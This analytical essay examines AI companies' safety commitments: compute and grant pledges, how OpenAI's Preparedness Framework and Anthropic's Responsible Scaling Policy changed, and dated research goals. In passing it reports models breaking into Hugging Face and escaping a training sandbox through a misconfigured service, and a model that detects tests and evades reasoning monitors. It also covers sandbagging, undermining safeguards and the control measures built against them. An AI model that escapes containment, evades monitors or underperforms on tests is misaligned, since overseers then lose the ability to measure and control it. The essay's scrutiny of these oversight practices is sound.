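A developer that promises a percentage should state what it is a percentage of. OpenAI could have pledged a percentage of all the compute it used in each quarter, or a fixed number of hours on a particular kind of chip. Older chips are slower, so if the Superalignment team had received the oldest fifth of OpenAI's chips, it could have done much less than a fifth of the company's computing.

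The pledge should also specify how the compute will be spread over time. "Over the next four years" sets an end date but allows a company to provide nothing for three years and then close the team. A quarterly minimum would have prevented this and been easy to administer, because OpenAI already reviewed its compute budgets every quarter.

It's harder to define what counts as safety research. OpenAI's 2023 post lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training, as an alignment technique. This training also makes a chatbot more useful to customers, so a company that counts all of it as safety could fulfil a large pledge by developing its products as usual. The company could also count monitoring like the kind OpenAI introduced in August 2026, although that is mostly a running cost. Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would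 still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew, but a pledge that covered safety-adjacent projects would be very hard to break.

No definition of safety research will sort every project neatly, but a company can list in advance the teams or projects it will count toward its pledge. If it later adds its content filters to the list, everyone can see that it has changed the terms.

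Finally, someone outside the company should measure how much compute safety research receives. Developers have a decent reason to keep their total compute secret, since rivals could use it to guess what they're training. But an auditor could inspect the company's usage logs and publish only the percentage. With such an audit, the public wouldn't have needed anonymous sources to find out how much compute the Superalignment team received.

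A pledge that covers all of this might read: "In every quarter of 2027, we will give the alignment teams listed below at least 10% of the chip-hours we use for research, on the same mix of hardware that our other researchers use. An outside auditor will check our logs and publish the percentage within 60 days." An alignment researcher might reasonably prefer this pledge to OpenAI's promise of 20%, even though the percentage is lower.

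There are good arguments against pledging a fixed share of computing power. A company's needs change from quarter to quarter, and researchers with more chips than they can use will probably waste some of them. Altman and Brockman responded to Leike's resignation by emphasising rigorous testing of models in development. A company that changes its research strategy in this way may conclude in good faith that it should move compute elsewhere.

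A company can easily avoid wasting pledged compute by reassigning whatever its alignment teams turn down, provided that it publishes how much they requested and how much they received. If OpenAI had published those two numbers every quarter, the Superalignment team's difficulties would have become public within months.

### Grants for outside researchers

Money is easier to count than compute, and outside recipients can confirm that it arrived. In February 2026 OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that this brought the fund to more than £27 million (about $34 million), so OpenAI's contribution is roughly 22% of the total.

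This pledge avoids most of the problems of the Superalignment pledge. It has a fixed sum, a named recipient and an outside administrator, Renaissance Philanthropy. The institute chooses the projects through its existing process, and OpenAI says its money doesn't influence the choice. This arrangement makes it harder for OpenAI to steer the money toward research that suits its products, although people running a fund might still hesitate to annoy a large donor if they hope for another donation.

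Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million. At Business Today's exchange rate, OpenAI's money would pay for about six of the largest projects or about 120 of the smallest. Anthropic, another leading developer, had a computing bill nearly a thousand times that sum in 2025.

But the comparison with computing costs somewhat understates the grant's value, because the fund supports work in fields such as game theory, cryptography and computational complexity, much of which doesn't require training a large model. OpenAI argues that frontier developers are best placed to do the research that needs the most compute, while independent teams can explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans. A million pounds could support a small group of mathematicians for several years, and they might find something that a company's own researchers, who have products to ship, wouldn't look for.

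Two earlier programmes were of similar size. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million together with philanthropic donors. That December, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, offered $10 million in grants for outside research on superalignment. These are the amounts offered, which may differ from what researchers eventually received.

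OpenAI has also pledged a small sum, $2 million, to a scientific network that will develop ways of measuring AI's risks and benefits for young people, according to its *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, published on 12 November 2026. This is safety research in the broad sense, but it has little to do with controlling superintelligent systems.

### Larger sums for other purposes

The biggest pledges tend not to be for alignment. Anthropic's promise of $200 million to study the economic effects of AI is about 27 times as large as OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project. Most of the pledges described here are OpenAI's, so they can't show which company is the most generous. They also don't show what any company spends on its own alignment staff, which is probably far more than it gives to outsiders.

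In September 2026 OpenAI pledged $1 billion for cyberdefence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the programme offers AI tools, training and technical help, starting with operators of essential services in the United States. The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026) describes the $1 billion as subsidised access to OpenAI's tools, which is different from a grant.

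The cost to OpenAI depends on how it values that access. If it normally charged a hospital $100,000 for a security tool, offered it for $40,000, and spent $20,000 running it, OpenAI could call this a $60,000 subsidy while still making $20,000 on the deal. The hospital may be much safer, and cheap access could prevent more harm than a research grant of the same nominal size. But a billion dollars of discounts doesn't necessarily cost OpenAI a billion dollars, and some of the hospitals will probably become paying customers.

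The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, made a separate pledge in March 2026 to give away $1 billion in grants over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The money is for life science and health research, and for reducing AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's. Some of it could therefore pay for safety research in the broad sense, but it won't necessarily go to alignment.

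This pledge has a sum and a deadline, around March 2027, and the Foundation's tax filings should eventually help outsiders check it. According to its filings, the Foundation gave away $7.6 million in 2024, so $1 billion in a year would be more than 130 times as much. It planned to hire a new executive director to oversee the grants. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that the tax forms are not well suited to showing how far OpenAI's activities serve its charitable mission. The forms could confirm that the Foundation had spent the $1 billion, but not whether the money did any good.

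The Foundation's largest pledge is also the hardest to check, because it has no time frame. In October 2025 the Foundation committed $25 billion to similar causes, about 19% of the $130 billion that OpenAI said the Foundation's stake in the company was worth. It could pay out $1 billion a year until 2050 or wait ten years before starting, and either would fit what it promised.

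## Safety frameworks that tie action to capability thresholds

The promises in a safety framework take effect when a model becomes dangerous enough, whereas pledges of compute and money have a deadline, if they have one at all. Tying action to danger suits a technology whose progress is hard to forecast, because the developer doesn't have to guess when the danger will arrive.

Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In a later review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) credited it with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Developers have kept borrowing from one another. For example, OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features the companies' policies share, such as conditions for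 halting development, a timetable for testing models and a procedure for updates. METR cautions, however, that each company has its own approach to managing risk.

### From a danger to a decision

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good example of these conditional promises. In it, OpenAI prepares only for severe harm, which it defines as an event that kills or badly injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks AI capabilities in three areas that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

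Next, the company sets thresholds, which describe what a dangerous model could do. OpenAI has two for each kind of ability, called High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the search for useful security flaws and the writing of code to exploit them. It reaches Critical if it could, without human help, find and exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it could invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

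OpenAI then tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because users may find ways around refusals, and gives it the best available tools. It runs automated tests first and sets in advance the scores that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by human experts. The Safety Advisory Group also relies on "holistic judgment", so the scores alone don't decide whether the model has reached a threshold. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because someone may later find a better way to use the same model.

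If the model has reached a threshold, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure whether the safeguards work. They consider malicious users and a misaligned model acting on its own. A model at the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, while one at the Critical threshold also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

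At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the decision whether to go ahead usually rests largely with executives who also run the business. OpenAI's leaders decide after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a report on the risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being risky anyway.

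### The research a framework requires

Each of these steps depends on research, but a framework requires the developer to do only some of it. OpenAI commits to keeping an account of how each danger it tracks could arise, and to developing or adopting tests for that danger. It also commits to starting work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

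That may be too late for safeguards nobody has invented yet. If a safeguard takes two years to develop and OpenAI sees the threshold coming six months ahead, the safeguard will arrive eighteen months late. OpenAI partly addresses this in its rules on self-improvement. A model is High in that category if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI wrote that by the time a model reaches High, the company will need to have made "significant progress" on the large-scale safety research and security that a Critical model would require.

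OpenAI has now reached that point. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the company's November 2026 finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly deployed model to be High in self-improvement. But OpenAI never specified how much progress would be significant, so outsiders can't check whether it has made enough.

OpenAI also lists five "Research Categories" for abilities it considers worrying but not yet ready for thresholds. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Another is undermining safeguards, for example by planting weaknesses in safety software. OpenAI commits to studying these abilities and improving ways to measure them, but sets no budget or deadline and promises to share summaries only "where feasible".

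Alignment research is largely optional under the framework. OpenAI lists several ways to argue that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. It could show that the model reliably follows human values or instructions, which would take alignment research. It could instead show that the model is too weak to act alone, that monitors would catch it, or that it has no access to anything it could damage. Having several lines of defence is sensible, but OpenAI could satisfy the framework for years with monitoring and locked-down computers while making little progress on alignment.

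On paper, Anthropic asks more of its own researchers. For models that could automate AI research, its policy includes ambitious security projects, a central record of important development work, and alignment assessments that draw on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). Anthropic also plans to make its internal testers better at finding potential jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its public bug-hunting programme combined. The policy introduces these plans with "We will", but most of them come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic says "are not hard commitments". Its firmest research duty is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months with the evidence for its view of its models, which requires running tests.

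Some evidence suggests that thresholds cause research. Anthropic reports that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to comply with its own rules on chemical and biological weapons. The claim is plausible because the rules required Anthropic to block material about these weapons before releasing the models.

### How OpenAI changed its framework

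OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) scored each model's risk from low to critical, before and after safeguards. It stated that "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed." The 2025 version dropped the low and medium levels and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

Both rules depend on OpenAI's judgement, but outsiders could challenge that judgement more easily under the older one. In 2023 OpenAI described medium cyber risk with examples, such as a model that more than doubled attackers' speed on key tasks. Critics could have argued that a released model exceeded this level even with its safeguards on. The 2025 version doesn't describe how much risk may remain with safeguards on.

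OpenAI made some thresholds easier to reach and others harder. In 2023 a model was Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", a standard nearly impossible to meet or test. The 2025 wording refers to "many" critical systems, which is easier to reach, so the strictest rules apply sooner. The self-improvement threshold became harder to reach. In 2023 a model met it by doing AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the compute needed for a task. The 2025 version requires either a superhuman AI researcher or progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. OpenAI also moved the ability to survive and replicate without human help from the Critical threshold to a Research Category, where it triggers no safeguards.

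OpenAI weakened its promise of outside checks. The 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework said that evaluations "will be audited by qualified, independent third-parties", although OpenAI could decide how often. Under the 2025 version, third parties evaluate a model's abilities "when available and feasible", if OpenAI decides that the release warrants it.

Some of OpenAI's reasons for the revision are good. OpenAI explained that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep pace. It also wrote that it had not used the low and medium levels in running the framework. Neither reason explains the change to outside audits. A company that releases models more often may have to limit outside audits to the most important ones, but it could still promise to have those audited.

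Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the rewrite that OpenAI announced in August to models approaching or reaching the Critical levels. The new version had apparently not appeared by early December, but OpenAI has already changed its practices. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), models and their safeguards must now pass a review before they move from research to use by employees, and again before public release. The published framework, which dates from 2025, requires less than this for many models, so it is out of date as a basis for judging OpenAI.

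### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly undefined, because nobody knew what safeguards much more capable models would need. Anthropic hoped that by the time its models reached those levels, governments would see the danger and help.

The October 2024 version kept the central promise not to train or deploy models "unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", but loosened many of the details. Anthropic extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than well. It also replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the thresholds. A model that could copy itself and survive independently would now trigger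 further study instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, the same month it began applying ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require stopping sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Relaxing a standard just before having to meet it looks bad. Anthropic's stated reason was that it was concerned about large numbers of people getting help with weapons from an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft.

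Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, ended the central promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, if a model could help a well-funded team design new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make it hard for even well-resourced attackers to jailbreak or steal it. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of such a model. This plan could fall well short of the recommendation, because Anthropic designed its rules for releasing ASL-3 models mainly to guard against less well-resourced attackers.

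Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

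Anthropic also found American politics increasingly hostile to regulation, so it could not count on governments to impose the same safeguards on everyone. It thought the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

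Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. This could be true, but every developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses. Anthropic also admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of a prediction, before facing the full consequences of keeping it.

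On the other hand, a promise that a company can't keep gives the public false comfort. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. Readers who dislike the new policy can see what Anthropic stopped promising. Anthropic must also now acknowledge in its Risk Reports when it thinks a model poses significant risks, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models.

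Later versions have strengthened some checks and weakened others. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In July, Version 3.4 narrowed guaranteed access to unredacted reports from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said it did this because a growing company has to restrict its most sensitive information.

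### When rivals are less careful

OpenAI may also reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the reduction won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the reduction publicly, and remain "more protective" than the rival.

These conditions are stricter than a general right to change the rules, but they could still let safety standards decline slowly. Suppose a rival releases a model that helps amateurs attack hospitals, with no safeguards. OpenAI could release a similar model with modest safeguards and argue that it added little risk, because attackers already had the rival's model. A third company could then point to both models and make the same argument. Neither later release would have raised the risk much, but hospitals would face three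 such models instead of one.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without any announcement. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards as part of an ordinary decision, and OpenAI might not think of this as using the clause.

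Anthropic has made two commitments to delay development, and both depend on its competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, in which case Anthropic will delay until its own safety matches theirs. It does not promise to delay when it is in a close race with careless competitors. That is perhaps the most dangerous situation, and it was the main reason for changing the policy.

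A model counts as highly capable only if it reaches Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. It reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In Anthropic's example, models normally gain the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, so doubling the speed would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Since July 2026 the threshold has explicitly excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles keep overall progress steady. A model that could help design a new pandemic virus but didn't reach this threshold would not trigger either commitment to delay.

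| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research promised | Tests for three tracked dangers, and study of five other abilities | Regular Risk Reports, plus research goals that aren't hard commitments |
| What the rivals clause changes | May lower safeguards | May require a delay |
| Evidence needed | Rigorous confirmation that a rival lacks comparable safeguards | Clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that all relevant rivals are safe |
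| If the evidence is unclear | Normal safeguards still apply | No duty to delay |

The last row matters most because companies keep their most advanced models and security measures secret, so the evidence will often be unclear, as Anthropic acknowledges. When a company is uncertain about its rivals, OpenAI's wording keeps the safeguards in place, while Anthropic's leaves the company free to continue, although Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. Anthropic could have kept its old promise and added an exit clause like OpenAI's, which would have dealt with careless rivals without requiring proof before the company had to be cautious.

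### What happened when Astra reached Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused the less secure work on Astra and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

OpenAI spent the next few weeks gathering evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. While taking this version, Astra found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended web browser and ran commands on the computer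 running it. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. It announced at the same time that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, and that only a small group of testers would at first have access to its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated two days later, includes alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

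The framework required OpenAI to protect a Critical model during development as well as after release, and the new security and monitoring were clearly attempts to do so. But the framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for the Critical level. OpenAI halted only some of the work on Astra. Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls, and on 28 August, four days before announcing the designation, OpenAI restarted a large run for future versions of the model.

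OpenAI could reply that the rule didn't apply until it had decided that Astra was Critical, and that by then it had worked out the safeguards. This reading is reasonable, but it gives a company a reason to postpone the decision while it keeps working. It's also unclear whether OpenAI ever specified a standard. Its September post describes what the safeguards must achieve, such as robustly preventing criminals from using Astra to attack critical systems, but gives no pass mark. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model", but it designated Astra Critical under the old version.

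Astra's case still shows that a threshold can affect a company's behaviour. OpenAI made the case public within a day, paused valuable work and restricted a product it wanted to sell. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the framework, because the Hugging Face break-in happened only weeks earlier. OpenAI attributes its two-week pause in some frontier training to that incident, and it might well have tightened security around Astra without any framework.

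### How sure is sure enough?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, thought the 2025 framework had a more sensible structure than the original and was much better on the risk of misaligned models inside the company. But he objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that its sections on safeguards don't require any particular level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's leaders could call a risk sufficiently minimised whether they required 80% or 99.9% confidence that a safeguard would prevent a catastrophe.

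OpenAI's framework requires staff to set a measure of success and a passing score for each safeguard. But it doesn't list those scores, and OpenAI can choose different ones for each model.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the framework doesn't help a reader decide whether this large improvement is enough. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and Astra has other protections, including classifiers and user bans, so the true risk is probably much lower. Under a framework with a level of assurance, OpenAI would have to estimate that overall risk and compare it with a limit it had already published.

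OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient, and no outsider has to agree. The blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra was High in self-improvement "rather than dodging", which suggests that OpenAI could have dodged. He also thought the new models probably weren't Critical in biology, but he wasn't confident. If an attentive critic can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold, a company that wants to release it has plenty of room to decide in its own favour.

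OpenAI's designation of Astra counts against the most cynical version of this criticism. OpenAI could probably have argued that breaking one browser and one operating system did not count as breaking "many" critical systems, but it chose the stricter reading. However, its ability to make such judgements also depends on who works there. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* reports the disputed changes to the Preparedness team and the recent departure of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety.

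A company can also avoid a threshold by deleting it. OpenAI's 2023 framework rated a model Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, arguing that it didn't meet the new criteria for severe harm and that other policies would cover it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this unconvincing and reported a recommendation from OpenAI's o3 model to restore persuasion at least as a research category. OpenAI's argument is consistent with its criteria, since manipulating voters may do great harm without killing thousands of people or happening all at once. But OpenAI introduced those criteria in the same revision that removed persuasion, so persuasion's failure to meet them is a weak reason for removing it.

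The tests may be getting less reliable, and better rules would not fix that. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model sandbags, the company should find a way around this or assume the highest plausible score, and if a model can undermine safeguards, the company must account for that in its case for those safeguards. But OpenAI can follow these instructions only if it notices what the model is doing.

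## Research agendas and dated research goals

Companies need better methods than they have today to detect when a model is hiding its abilities, and their safety frameworks set no date for developing them. Developers describe this kind of work in research agendas, usually without deadlines. Anthropic has also published dated goals, and enough of the dates have passed to see how it treats them.

### Agendas without deadlines

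Google DeepMind set out its agenda in April 2025 in a paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The paper divides the dangers of advanced AI into misuse by people, misalignment, unintentional mistakes by a model, and harm that arises when many people and systems interact and no single one is at fault. DeepMind concentrates on misuse and misalignment. To address misalignment, it first tries to train a well-behaved model, partly through amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. It also monitors what the model does and restricts what it can access, in case the training fails.

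Outside researchers can use an agenda like this to see which problems the company considers unsolved, and to criticise its assumptions before it has built anything on them. But the agenda commits the company to very little. DeepMind's plan against misuse is to find dangerous abilities early and then protect them with security, access limits and monitoring. This scores two on the specificity count, for specifying who will act and what they will do. DeepMind could abandon amplified oversight next month without breaking a promise, and that freedom is reasonable for a method that may not work.

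Meta, Microsoft and xAI have published safety frameworks, which are not research agendas in this sense.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, is closer to a set of rules than to a research agenda. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, but OpenAI admits that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in complex new ways at each level of capability.

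The Indian Express reports that OpenAI advises developers to attack their own sandboxes, the closed-off environments in which models train, using versions of the model saved partway through training. OpenAI also advises them to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds at which this would block further work.

OpenAI's advice about responsibility may matter more. It recommends that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review each safety case, and that any one of them be able to veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI also says that the managers in charge of the training should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, and that the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time.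 In August OpenAI had written only that it expected staff to pause suspicious activity. An automatic pause would help when the person on duty is asleep or reluctant to act.

The automatic pause scores two points because OpenAI specifies the action and the condition for it. It gets no point for who will act, because OpenAI presents the pause as good practice for developers in general, and the word "should" leaves open whether OpenAI itself has implemented it. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has begun to put the recommendations into effect. OpenAI says it is working on a framework to codify them but gives no date.

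The guidelines also fall short of a safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe enough. A list of precautions can only supply evidence for that argument. To argue that a model can't escape its sandbox, for example, a developer would have to report the results of attacks on the sandbox, explain why the attackers were at least as capable as the model, and say how many successful attacks would be too many. OpenAI recommends the attacks but leaves the rest of the argument to whoever writes the safety case.

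*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, whereas OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. Starting with training makes sense, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before their release. But a model that trains without incident may still cause harm once employees give it access to their email and code.

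The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough, but thought a company that fully carried them out would be "miles ahead of where we are today". Full implementation matters because a company could adopt the easy recommendations, such as storing records securely, and postpone the ones that would let a safety manager stop a profitable run.

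In its post of 18 November, OpenAI extended the account to the rest of a model's life. The company relies mainly on containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when employees use a model, and protection against misuse once the public has it. IT之家's coverage of the post reports several details. OpenAI's frontier training environments no longer have live internet access. After a model in training got out through a misconfigured address-lookup service on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off the output of research models within 35 seconds of a stop order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so it works even if a research team forgot to build an off switch into its experiment.

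The 35-second figure is the most specific item in any of these agendas. It scores four, with one point each for who, what, by when and on what condition, and a visitor could check it with a stopwatch. However, the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order, and under OpenAI's August targets the steps before that could take an hour.

Most of the November post describes what OpenAI does now. This is more useful to an inspector than a plan would be, but the post contains few new promises about research. OpenAI says it is continuing to introduce safety cases, which require stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, and that these safety cases will slow its releases. It doesn't specify how strong the evidence has to be.

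### OpenAI's date for automated research

OpenAI sets dates for what its models will be able to do. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached an earlier goal, an automated research intern. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work.

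The only comparable date for OpenAI's safety research comes from 2023, when the company set itself a four-year deadline for solving superintelligence alignment. That deadline falls in July 2027, eight months before the date for the automated researcher, but OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in 2024. Its more recent promises about safety research are open-ended. In an online policy statement, OpenAI says it "will continue pursuing technical solutions to alignment and monitoring", a promise it could keep with one person working on them. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI also promised to publish its progress on perplexity, its preferred measure of model capability. These figures would help outsiders see how fast models are improving, but not whether safety research is keeping up.

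| Source | Passage | Elements settled | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2025 | Prevent misuse by finding dangerous abilities early and protecting them | Who, what | 2 |
| OpenAI, 28 September 2026 | A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time | What, on what condition | 2 |
| OpenAI, 18 November 2026 | Can cut off research models within 35 seconds of a stop order | Who, what, by when, on what condition | 4 |
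| OpenAI, policy statement | Continue pursuing technical solutions to alignment and monitoring | Who | 1 |
| OpenAI, research target | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Who, what, by when | 3 |

The difference may have an innocent explanation. Developers have years of data on how models improve with more computing power, so they can roughly forecast what models will be able to do in 2028. They have no equally good measure of alignment, so a date for solving it would mean little.

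OpenAI could also point out that an automated researcher would speed up alignment research, which was the idea behind Superalignment. But the 2023 plan was for a machine that worked on alignment, whereas the 2028 target doesn't reserve any of the automated researcher's time for it. OpenAI will be under commercial pressure to use most of that time to build better products.

### How a roadmap goal works

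Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap covers security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. When Anthropic finishes or substantially changes a goal, it moves the goal to a separate archive, *Previous goals*, where readers can compare the old wording with the result.

One of Anthropic's goals from 19 February 2026 was to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of red-teaming its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The method was meant to work at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. Anthropic worried that state-sponsored attackers might be more skilled than these participants.

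Anthropic described its confidence in meeting the goal as "moderate" because it had a technical approach in mind but research progress is hard to predict. As a test, it would report whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those of the bounty hunters. Anthropic promises on the roadmap to announce whether it achieves its goals, so readers knew where to look for the result.

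The goal scores six on the specificity count. It has no condition, and its exit terms are too vague to qualify. Anthropic says only that its roadmap is "subject to change" and that it will try to avoid making goals less ambitious just because it can't carry them out. It doesn't say who may change a goal or what other reasons would justify a change.

Companies rarely say how confident they are that they will keep a promise, but doing so makes failure easier to interpret. If a company misses a goal it called highly likely, it has misjudged its own work, while missing a goal it called unlikely is no surprise. Stating confidence also lets a company set hard goals without pretending to be sure of meeting them. Anthropic's summaries of its current goals don't state a confidence level, so readers may not be able to judge next year's results this way.

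### The record since February 2026

This table lists every goal on Anthropic's roadmap and in its archive as of 24 November 2026. The two security "moonshots" (ambitious projects that might not work) have separate rows because they turned out differently.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome | Anthropic's reason for any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three security moonshots | 1 April 2026 | Met: two projects, logged on 2 April | None needed |
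| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March | Set no follow-up goal because other internal processes would keep the work moving |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Met | Replaced with two new policy goals |
| Mock secure research environment, first phase | 15 May, then 30 September 2026 | Postponed, then met in part | Moved resources to broader security improvements |
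| Prototype of provable inference | 30 September 2026 | Met | Renamed it because other methods could also work |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution (alignment) | 1 October 2026 | Met in part, then retired on 19 October | Wants time to consider which alignment goals are most effective |
| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October | Removed as complete |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open | New in October |
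| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open | No change |
| "Eyes on everything" monitoring of internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open | No change |
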